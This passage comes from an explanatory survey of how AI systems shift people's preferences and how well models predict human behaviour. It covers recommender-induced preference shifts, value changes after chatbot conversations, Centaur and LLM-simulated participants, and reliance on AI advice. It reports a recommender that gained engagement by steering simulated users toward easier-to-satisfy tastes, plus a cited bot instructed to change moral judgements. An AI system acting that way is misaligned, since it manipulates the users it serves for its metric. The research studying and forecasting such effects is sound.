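Comparing totals under different wants also assumes that a 3 after the messages means as much as a 3 before them. Her choices can't confirm this. If we added 10 to both of her later values, she would make the same choices, but the messages would look far more beneficial when scored by her wants at each moment.

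Carroll and colleagues consider eight standards. One scores events by the wants the person would have developed without the system. Another allows only policies that score at least as high as doing nothing under every possible θ. This standard would rule out the adviser's messages, because they score lower than doing nothing under her first wants. It would also rule out most attempts to educate or persuade anyone, and in Bob's case it permits only inaction. The researchers conclude that each of the eight either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be practical.

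They also point out that the same change in values could seem good in a different story. If the scans were more accurate than the doctor and the messages explained why, most people would approve of the switch, though the values would still go from 2 and 1 to 1 and 3. To judge the messages, we therefore need to know how they changed her mind as well as what she will want later.

### Forecasting shifts in recommender systems

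Developers want to predict how a new recommender will change users' preferences before they release it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model to do this, using records of what an old recommender showed people and what they picked. The model estimates a user's current preferences from their history. A noisy-rational choice rule then uses the estimate to predict the user's next pick, and training adjusts the model until its predictions match the records.

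To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers use a model to simulate a user. The recommender chooses what to show, the model picks an item, and the researchers add that pick to the history and repeat. They need data from varied recommenders because the model has to work on histories unlike any it was trained on.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe real users' preferences directly. The simulated users drifted towards preferences that the recommender made convenient. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. A recommender trained for long-run engagement got more of it by moving simulated users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' preferences at each moment, it scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a recommender that optimised only for the next step. Judged by users' initial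 preferences, it scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the other.

The learned model predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a method that knew the true rules of preference change, but it was less accurate about the harm. It estimated that the long-run recommender would score 1.28 when judged by users' initial preferences, while the true score was −0.08. It correctly ranked that recommender below versions trained with penalties for shifting preferences. These tests give more support for using such a model to compare recommenders than for trusting its estimate of how much harm one will do. Real users may also change in ways that the simulation left out.

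Predictions depend heavily on the assumed rule for how preferences change. Repeated exposure, for example, might strengthen a taste through familiarity or weaken it through boredom. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei and Haupt (2022) simulated several rules drawn from psychology and found they produced distinct behaviour. They also showed that measures of engagement and diversity can fail to reveal whether a recommender is serving people well.

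Behaviour can change for weeks without any clear change in wants. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) studied a short-video platform that sent users reminders to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign. In Luo's account, the campaign revealed strong existing demand for the content it promoted, and the algorithm learned to supply more of it. A forecaster who looked only at hours of use might conclude that the messages had made people want to stay up.

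### Shifts after conversations with language models

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a neutral conversation changes what people consider important. In the study, 200 American adults advised strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Three-quarters of them first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to help people reason and never to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Everyone completed a values questionnaire before this task, just after it, and after a further dilemma without AI.

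Just after the conversations, people gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones. On a scale from 1 to 6, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than in the reading group, and it came mainly from higher ratings of values such as achievement and power. After the next dilemma, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time spent thinking may explain part of the shift.

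A longer study found a change that was still there after a month of use. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a study done with OpenAI, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

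| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The study assigned topics at random, so the difference between the rows is good evidence that personal conversations caused much of the change. It measured what people said they would choose but didn't track whom they actually turned to. It also ended when the conversations did, so it can't show how long the change lasts afterward.

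It is less clear that people's underlying wants changed. In two shorter experiments by the same researchers, people described an emotional experience to either an AI or a stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. But people who had talked to the AI found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. They may have already wanted support and learned that an AI could provide it. To test this, researchers could tell people how supportive others had found the AI, without letting them talk to it, and see whether their choices changed as much.

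In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Those whose model used their earlier conversations or survey answers sought advice and shared information differently from the rest. A forecast for one version of a system may therefore fail once developers give it a memory.

### Momentary and lasting changes

In psychology research, Simon (2008) found that people's preferences changed as they worked towards a decision, then returned to where they had started, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Deliberate attempts to persuade people can have longer effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which five-minute chats with a bot instructed to change people's moral judgements still had an effect two weeks later.

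A single measurement right after a message can't show how much of a shift will last. Suppose that on the day of the messages the woman values the scan at 3 and the doctor's check at 1. If a week later she values the scan at 1.5 and the check at 2 again, most of the shift was temporary, and a model fitted to her first answers would wrongly predict that she will keep buying scans.

Giving people something to lose also helps show whether they want what they chose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had participants pick a book, offered them a dollar to give it up, and let them change that decision after learning which books were sponsored. Someone who only went along with the chatbot should take the dollar rather than keep the book.

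Even a want that fades within the hour can matter if the person acts on it before it fades. If the woman signs up for a year of scans on the day she values them at 3, she will still be paying for them after she goes back to preferring her doctor.

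## Models trained on human data and language models as simulated participants

We set the consistency parameter to 2 in the choice rule for the woman with the mole, and researchers chose the form of the rule. With enough records of real choices, a computer can learn both the parameter values and the form.

### Learning from thousands of gambles

In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published choices13k, a collection of people's choices in about 13,000 problems. A problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. A flexible model needs this many problems because it could fit a few dozen perfectly by memorising the answers.

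*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes a neural network, a program trained by adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the data. The network captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. It learned the S-shaped value curve of prospect theory from people's choices alone. It also learned that the value people place on an amount depends on the context, which no theory had formalised.

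Psychologists can use a network like this to check a theory, even though the network doesn't explain anyone's choices. People choose partly at random, so even a perfect theory would make some wrong predictions. If the network correctly predicts choices that the theory gets wrong, those choices weren't random and the theory is missing something. Another team trained a network on 82.8 million moves from a board game called 4-in-a-row and used it to find failures in a model of human planning that they could not have seen in the raw data.

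Peterson's network only works on gambles, though. It has no way to take in a written warning about a mole.

### Building Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model meant to predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1, Meta's language model with 70 billion parameters, trained further on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

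The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text. In one experiment, the text states how leafy and branchy a tree is, which key the participant pressed to plant or reject it, and how many points they earned. Given the text up to a key press, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible key.

Developers call this kind of further training fine-tuning. Adjusting all 70 billion weights would take a great deal of computing, so the researchers left them unchanged and added small grids of new ones:

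output = X × W + α × X × L₁ × L₂

X is the input to one layer of the network, W is the layer's original grid of weights, L₁ and L₂ are the new grids, and α sets how much the new part counts. Suppose W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million weights. L₁ is 8,000 by 8 and L₂ is 8 by 8,000, so together they have only 128,000. Across the whole model, the number of new weights was 0.15% of the original number, and training took about five days on one graphics processor. The training scored only the predictions of participants' responses, so it did not reward Centaur for getting better at writing instructions.

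### New people and changed tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood:

score = −log(probability the model gave to the choice the person made)

Lower scores are better. Guessing between two options gives an average score of 0.69, which is −log(0.5). The table converts each average score back into a typical probability.

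| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Existing cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three options to choose from | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

In the second row, participants travelled by magic carpet in a game that was always set on spaceships in the training data. In the third, they chose repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs. Psych-101 had similar experiments with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. It had no experiments on logical reasoning. Centaur beat the existing cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments.

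Some of these comparisons give Centaur an advantage. In the three-option experiment, the cognitive model was right 38% of the time, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. The researchers had fitted its parameters to a two-option experiment and reused them. Comparing Centaur with Llama is more informative for this experiment. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, also point out that psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately, while this test used the same parameters for everyone. Centaur could adapt to each person by reading their earlier choices.

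Centaur's accuracy depends heavily on those earlier choices. In two experiments, including choices13k, the Centaur team had the model predict each response without seeing the others, and it did only about as well as the cognitive models. An adviser that has talked with the woman for months could therefore get more accurate predictions from a model like Centaur than an adviser that has just met her.

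Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on the same data to see how much size matters. Size hardly mattered on familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion weights could match one with 70 billion if its added grids were large enough. On eighteen new experiments, the larger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen predicted people's choices better than the best language model without any fine-tuning. Centaur is larger than all fourteen, and in later tests on new tasks it improved on its starting model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. People reading a chatbot's advice are in a very different situation from most of the Psych-101 participants, so a forecaster should expect results more like those for new experiments.

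### Whether the models use the instructions

A model can predict well for the wrong reason. If most participants in an experiment alternate between two keys, a model can score well by alternating too, whatever the experiment is about.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, looked for such shortcuts in the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one version they deleted the instructions, in another they deleted everything except each participant's key presses, and in a third they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, whatever the surrounding text.

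Centaur kept predicting what the participants had done instead of following the instruction, and it did so better than the cognitive models in all four tasks. The same was true when it had no instructions. Given only the key presses, it still beat the cognitive models in two tasks. Its predictions were always best with the original text, so the parts that Liu and Ding removed had been helping it. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

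The test with the letter J is less damaging than it first appears, because the rest of the text still showed a participant pressing various keys. A careful human reader asked to predict that participant's next key might also disregard the instruction to press J. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur continues a story about a participant in every experiment. If so, it treated the instruction as an odd sentence in the story.

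Oh and Gobet ran a broader test, using eight of their models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing was left after they removed part of the text:

share kept = (score from guessing − score after removal) / (score from guessing − original score)

Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage. When the researchers also replaced the details of what participants saw and earned with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the share fell to −12%, which is worse than guessing. With only the choices left, it was −26%. The altered text looked unlike anything in the training data, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, the drop would be hard to explain if the models had mostly learned to continue patterns of key presses. These models were smaller relatives of Centaur, so the results may not hold for Centaur itself.

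Both teams found that removing the instructions did limited harm to the predictions, which could be a problem for forecasting how people respond to an AI adviser. If the mole adviser explains at the start that it raises many false alarms, real users might take its later warnings less seriously, and a model that makes little use of opening text could miss that change.

### Predicting the next choice and simulating a whole session

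When Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice, its input includes that participant's previous forty-nine choices. To simulate a new participant, it has to generate all fifty choices, and each one is added to the input for the next. An early mistake can therefore affect all the later ones.

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game. One button pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 turns the two swap without warning. A participant might press the first button for 55 turns, notice the change, and press the second for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" would correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if we use the rule to simulate a participant who starts with the first button, the simulated participant presses it on all 100 turns, despite the swap.

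Centaur had some of the same trouble. It predicted choices in this game better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it switched buttons after the swap less clearly than Llama. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to press buttons at random. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning program, not people, though people are known to switch after several turns. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by losing track of the current one.

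The Centaur paper had reported more encouraging simulations. In the horizon task, people choose between two options and have either one free turn or six. Centaur's simulated participants scored 54.1 on average and real participants scored 52.8, and both explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues simulated the same task and found that Centaur did not reproduce its main effect, that people explore more when they have more turns left. The similar average scores don't contradict this result because the teams used different measures, but their findings about exploration are hard to reconcile.

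For some forecasts, predicting the next choice is enough. If the mole adviser has a record of how the woman responded to its last ten messages, it only needs to predict her response to the eleventh. But a company that wants to know how users will behave after a month of messages it hasn't sent yet has to simulate the whole month.

### Prediction without explanation

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this tells us much about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that the same method would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model has none of the basic limits of human thought, and so behaves in very implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. Critics told O'Grady (2025), who covered the dispute for *Science*, that Centaur could recall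 far more digits and respond faster than people can.

Binz and colleagues call a model that predicts behaviour a first step towards a theory of cognition, so the two sides disagree more about how useful Centaur will be than about what it is. Namazova and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, think a simulator does not have to explain anything. They compare it with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

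The missing limits could cause bad forecasts even if the forecaster doesn't care about theories of cognition. A model without human memory limits might not predict that the woman will forget the warning before the clinic opens.

The Centaur paper includes a case study of how a model nobody can interpret might help improve one that people can understand. Participants had chosen between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of both. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text before answering, to generate a possible explanation of the choices from the data. The explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. This rule fitted the data better than the three rules in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.

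The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. When the researchers changed the rule so that people weigh both considerations at once, it fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

### Ordinary language models as participants

Researchers often simulate participants with an ordinary language model instead of training a special one. They describe a study to the model, have it answer as a participant would, and repeat this for as many simulated participants as they need. If the results were reliable, the mole adviser's developers could test ten wordings of a warning in an afternoon without frightening real people.

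*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) applied this approach to experiments on business decisions. In one, people forecast a number that changes from period to period, and the main measurement is how far they move from their last forecast towards the latest result. When the underlying level is stable, the latest result is only noise and they should not move, but real participants moved 59% of the way. When the level changes a lot, they moved 89% of the way, close to the correct 94%.

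The language models made both of these mistakes, but all of them reacted less than people did. This made them more rational than people in the stable case and less rational in the unstable one. A researcher could have learned from the simulation that people overreact to noise, but not by how much.

Researchers often report a correlation between predicted and real effects, which makes these two kinds of success easy to confuse. Suppose three wordings of a warning would raise the share of users who see a doctor by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, and a simulation predicts 6, 12 and 18. The correlation is perfect, and the developers would correctly choose the third wording. But they would expect three times as many extra visits as they get, and the clinic might hire too many staff as a result.

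Simulated participants can also be too much alike. If one user in twenty panics on reading the word "malignant", a thousand copies of a typical user would include none of the users the developers most need to know about. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with gambles in which language models were set to vary their answers and reasoned before answering. Across a sample of 1,000 decisions, each model still gave the same answer every time it repeated a decision.

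### Simulating a particular person

Telling the model who to simulate can add variety. A "digital twin" is a simulated participant built to answer as one real person, using their personal details, past answers or an interview with them.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested a simple version of this on Psych-201, a larger collection covering about 208,000 people. Before each participant's session, they added a short written interview that gave details such as the person's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis, when available. They then checked whether this improved the models' predictions of that person's choices.

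The interviews made almost no difference, with effects ranging from 0.02 standard deviations worse to 0.02 better depending on the model. The effect was no larger in studies of how behaviour changes with age, where knowing someone's age should help. Earlier research had found that such descriptions can make a simulated population's answers look more realistic as a whole, so a model may produce a believable mix of people without being able to predict what any one of them will do.

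This is good evidence that a few demographic facts don't help much with prediction, but weaker evidence against richer digital twins, because a long interview about someone's fears and past decisions contains far more information. The models also had access to the participant's earlier choices in the same session, which may already have provided most of the information an interview would. For the woman with the mole, a record of what she did after previous warnings is probably more useful than her age and nationality.

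### How rational the models take people to be

Liu and colleagues tested whether language models can predict how people choose. They asked five models from 2024 which gamble a person would pick in 9,831 problems from choices13k. Their benchmark was the strictest form of rational choice, under which a person always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff.

People's actual choices correlated at 0.48 with this benchmark. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the benchmark and only 0.61 with what people did. It made similar choices when asked to choose for itself. More capable models generally predicted more rational behaviour. When asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to real human choices.

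Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but not much better. GPT-4-Turbo seemed to weigh the probabilities correctly in some cases and ignore them completely in others.

With reasoning, GPT-4o's average squared error was about 0.16. A forecaster would get the same error by predicting that everyone will make a choice that 60% of people make, since (1 − 0.6)² is 0.16. In the mole example, a model that assumes strict rationality would predict that every user who puts her risk at 31% sees a doctor, instead of 61% of them.

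Liu and colleagues also tested the models on inverse inference, showing them 47 choices between sets of sweets or electric shocks and asking which choices were the strongest evidence that someone liked a particular item. For the sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. Both rankings were close to the one expected if the person choosing is nearly rational. People choose irrationally but assume that others are rational, and the language models' rankings seem to reflect the same assumption.

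This may be why simulated participants look so convincing. If a developer thinks a simulated patient responds just as a real one would, the developer and the model may be making the same mistake, which only a comparison with real behaviour can reveal. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) found that, in programmes that encourage healthier habits, language models predicted behaviour about as well as human raters who had read descriptions of the people involved, but both sets of predictions differed from what people really did.

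### Models from 2025 and 2026

Tests of newer models mostly measure the models' own choices, which are only indirect evidence of what they would predict people to choose. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had several of these models choose between a gamble and a guaranteed amount.

| Model | Took the gamble when it was better on average | When it was worse | When it was equal |
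|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |

All four usually took the option with the higher average payoff. When the average payoffs were equal, they preferred the sure amount, as a cautious person would. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found larger differences between models. Some avoided risk more than people did and others sought it, so simulated patients could seem timid or reckless depending on the model used. Models may also differ from people in the goals they choose. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports such differences in a study that included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur.

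Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin (2026) gave language models a wide range of experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. If we asked such a model to play the woman with the mole, it might well put her risk at the correct 31%, although many real people would neglect the base rate and give a much higher number.

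Part of the cause may be post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a helpful assistant. In the Psych-201 study, assistants predicted human behaviour less well than the base models they came from in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, around 0.1 standard deviations, but it has grown. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models kept improving. The study suggests that training a model to give correct answers overwrites what it learned about human error. Centaur's improvement on new tasks suggests that further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like.

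In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and the assistants made from them predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other games with several rounds. The base models predicted better in nearly ten times as many comparisons as the assistants did. But the assistants predicted better in single-round games, in choices between lotteries, and in the first round of the longer games.

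Shapira and colleagues think that people start out close to what theory recommends, then begin to reward, punish and adapt to one another. This may also explain why the assistants did worse on Psych-201, where a session often contains many choices in a row. If the pattern holds for medical advice, an assistant could better predict how the woman responds to her first warning, but after three false alarms, a base model given the whole history would probably predict her response better.

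## Predicting how people respond to AI advice

To predict how far people will follow an AI's advice, researchers first need a way to measure reliance, the extent to which a person's final decision follows the advice. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes the standard experiment, which decision researchers call the judge-advisor system. A person answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then answers again.

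Suppose the woman with the mole guesses that the skin clinic will take 40 days to see her. The adviser predicts 60 days, and she changes her guess to 46. Her weight on advice is the share of the distance that she moved:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer) = (46 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.3

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. Whether 0.3 is sensible depends on how accurate she and the adviser are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate mixture has this weight:

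best weight = (her typical error)² / [(her typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

If the adviser's typical error is half the person's own, the best weight for her to give the advice is 0.8, so at 0.3 she relies on the advice too little. If its error is twice hers, the best weight is 0.2. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a benchmark of this kind, the best performance achievable by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's recommendation.

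### What an average weight hides

Like an average weight on evidence in Grether's rule, an average weight on advice can hide large differences between people. An average of 0.3 could come from 30 people who adopt the advice and 70 who ignore it, and real responses can be similarly split. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, 377 people in the United States judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. They gave a probability, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. They left it unchanged 78.6% of the time, often because the AI already agreed with them. About 8.5% of the participants never changed an answer in 160 rounds, and another 80.1% changed their answer in fewer than half the rounds.

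On average, people moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They changed their answer in only about a fifth of cases, so the average change in those cases was about 33 points. A forecaster who predicted a 7-point shift every time would be wrong about almost every response.

The weight can also be extreme or undefined when the advice is close or equal to the first answer. If the woman had guessed 59 days and changed her guess to 61, her weight on advice would be 2. If she had guessed 60, the formula would divide by zero, although hearing the adviser agree might well have made her more confident.

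The weight also doesn't measure how hard someone thought before accepting the advice. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that people agreed with algorithmic advice as often as with human advice but took longer to accept it. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, then decides. The threshold was higher for algorithmic advice, so people seemed to want more evidence before accepting or rejecting it. A user in a hurry might not wait for that evidence, and a forecast based only on how often people agreed would not account for this.

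### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) recounts the best-known evidence. In experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people were especially reluctant to use an algorithmic forecaster after seeing it perform, even if they had watched it beat a human. In 2019 Castelo and colleagues reported that consumers discounted algorithmic advice on tasks they thought were subjective or needed human judgement, based on online experiments with over 1,400 people and field studies with over 56,000.

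Other researchers have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* cites Logg and colleagues as one example.

Two reviews from 2025 try to explain the conflict. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. Co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that both conditions are necessary. According to MIT Sloan, the review covered more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants, and people tended to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or estimating when a painting was made.

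On this account, the woman might prefer the adviser to judge a photograph of her mole, but a doctor to decide whether removing it is worth a scar. The framework is harder to use for forecasting than it looks, because coders, rather than participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each study and how much the task needed personalization. Participants in the older studies may have thought AI was less capable than the coders did.

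The other review, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would fall below a randomly chosen rating of the alternative about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it. Because the average is so small and unstable, it is of very little use for predicting one person's response to one message. People who prefer a doctor may also still follow an app's advice, especially late in the evening when no doctor is available.

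### Inferring reliance when there is no first answer

Most apps show their advice immediately and never record what the user would have said alone. If a user and the app both call a mole malignant, the app may have persuaded the user, or the user may have thought so anyway. Asking for the user's answer first would show which, but it could also change how they use the advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared showing advice immediately with other arrangements. The alternatives could make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but people were then more likely to miss or reject correct advice, and overall performance stayed the same.

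A hidden-reliance model estimates the missing first answer. It uses questions that people answered without help to work out how skilled each person is and how hard each question is. From these it calculates θ, the probability that a person would have got a particular question right alone. The model assumes that people keep their own answer if the AI agrees with it, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability s. When the AI is right, this gives:

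P(final answer is right) = θ + (1 − θ) × s

Suppose people would get 60% of questions right alone and 84% right when an AI gives them correct advice. Then 0.84 = 0.6 + 0.4 × s, where s is the share of otherwise wrong answers that the advice corrects, so s is 0.6. People agree with the AI 84% of the time, but its advice changes only 24 answers in every 100.

The switching probability, s, depends on how confident people are in their own answer, how confident the AI appears, and how accurate the AI is in general. The model has a separate value of s for each combination, so it can show whether people weigh their own confidence against their belief in the AI without assuming a formula for how they do it. The model also has to infer how confident people would have been in their own answer, because nobody recorded that either.

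The model's developers tested it on 60 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, sometimes with an AI's help. Depending on the group, the AI was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. Using the model, the developers inferred that people switched to the AI's answer more often when they were unsure, when the AI looked confident, and when the AI was more accurate. Switching could be observed directly in another 75 people, who answered alone before seeing the advice, and it followed the same broad pattern.

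These participants used the AI well. The average participant's inferred strategy was in or near the top 10% of those the researchers considered. But most people are good at recognising chairs and dogs, and the participants saw the correct answer after every photograph. The woman with the mole has little skill at judging moles, and may wait weeks for a biopsy to show whether the adviser was right. The model also assumes that people try as hard when they can see the advice as when they can't. If she looks at the mole less carefully because the adviser has already answered, the model will count some of that inattention as switching.

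### How people generalise about what an AI can do

People can't test an AI on every question, so they generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. It maps one question and the AI's answer to the person's belief about whether the AI would get a different question right.

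The researchers surveyed people, asking them to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. People then saw how the model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The 18,972 responses covered 79 tasks, from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs where people would, and used more of those.

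BERT could also predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. On the test, it had a 0.81 probability of ranking a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs above one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The probability was 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right, and 0.64 for GPT-4 given ten examples. BERT predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

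The researchers chose the test pairs from those that BERT rated most and least likely to change beliefs, which probably made them easier to tell apart than ordinary pairs. Each test result was the majority response of at least eight people. The score is therefore good evidence that people generalise in consistent ways, but it doesn't show how well BERT predicts what one person will think.

These generalisations can make a better AI less useful. In an example from the paper, one AI can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People see that the first is limited and give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. They assume that the second can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, it gets a third of them wrong.

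To look for this in real systems, Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would have about them:

score = y × b + k × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will be correct, and k is how much mistakes matter. They averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. With k = 1, GPT-4 did best, at 0.569. With k = 99, which suits a user who relies on an answer only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 did worst, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca did best, at 0.392. At this setting, the score almost entirely reflects how much people doubt the answers that the model gets wrong. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca amounts to a percentage point or two of doubt, so it is weak evidence that more capable models mislead people more.

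Those systems are now old, but people's expectations were still inaccurate in a more recent study. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI help to save them about 69 seconds per task. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones. Participants expected it to speed up 18 of the 24 tasks, but only three became significantly faster.

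### Learning about one AI across several tasks

Biswas and colleagues tracked how 240 American adults' beliefs about an AI changed over three tasks. The AI was a script that was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order. In each round they either let the AI answer or answered themselves, then saw the correct answer and said how likely the AI was to be right next time.

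The researchers built a Bayesian benchmark for each person by asking how their belief would change if the AI's next answer was right, and if it was wrong. Take someone who starts at 60% and says that they would go up to 64% or down to 54%. A Bayesian would respond like this if the 60% rested on nine earlier answers. From then on, the benchmark is:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

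The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of imagined earlier answers (here 9), and t is the number of real answers seen so far. After one right answer, the belief should rise by 0.4/10, or 4 points.

On average, people's beliefs moved only about half as far as the benchmark, so this person would go up to about 62%. The first-round benchmark is what people said they would do, so a slope of a half means they changed their minds less than they had expected to. Noise in those hypothetical answers may also explain some of the shortfall, since it would pull the estimated slope towards zero.

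Their beliefs then predicted whether they would hand the next question to the AI. In a statistical model that included both measures, believing the AI was 10 points more accurate multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.21, and being 10 points more confident in oneself multiplied them by about 0.86. For someone with an even chance of delegating, the first would raise that chance to about 55% and the second would lower it to about 46%. This supports the idea that people compare the AI with themselves. However, participants had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, whereas the woman with the mole can read the advice and judge whether it sounds right.

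Since beliefs also carried over from one task to the next, the order of tasks matters for a forecast. A user who first sees the adviser answer questions about sunscreen very well will probably trust its first mole warning more than a user who has just seen it get a bus timetable wrong.

### Recommendations from an unexplained source

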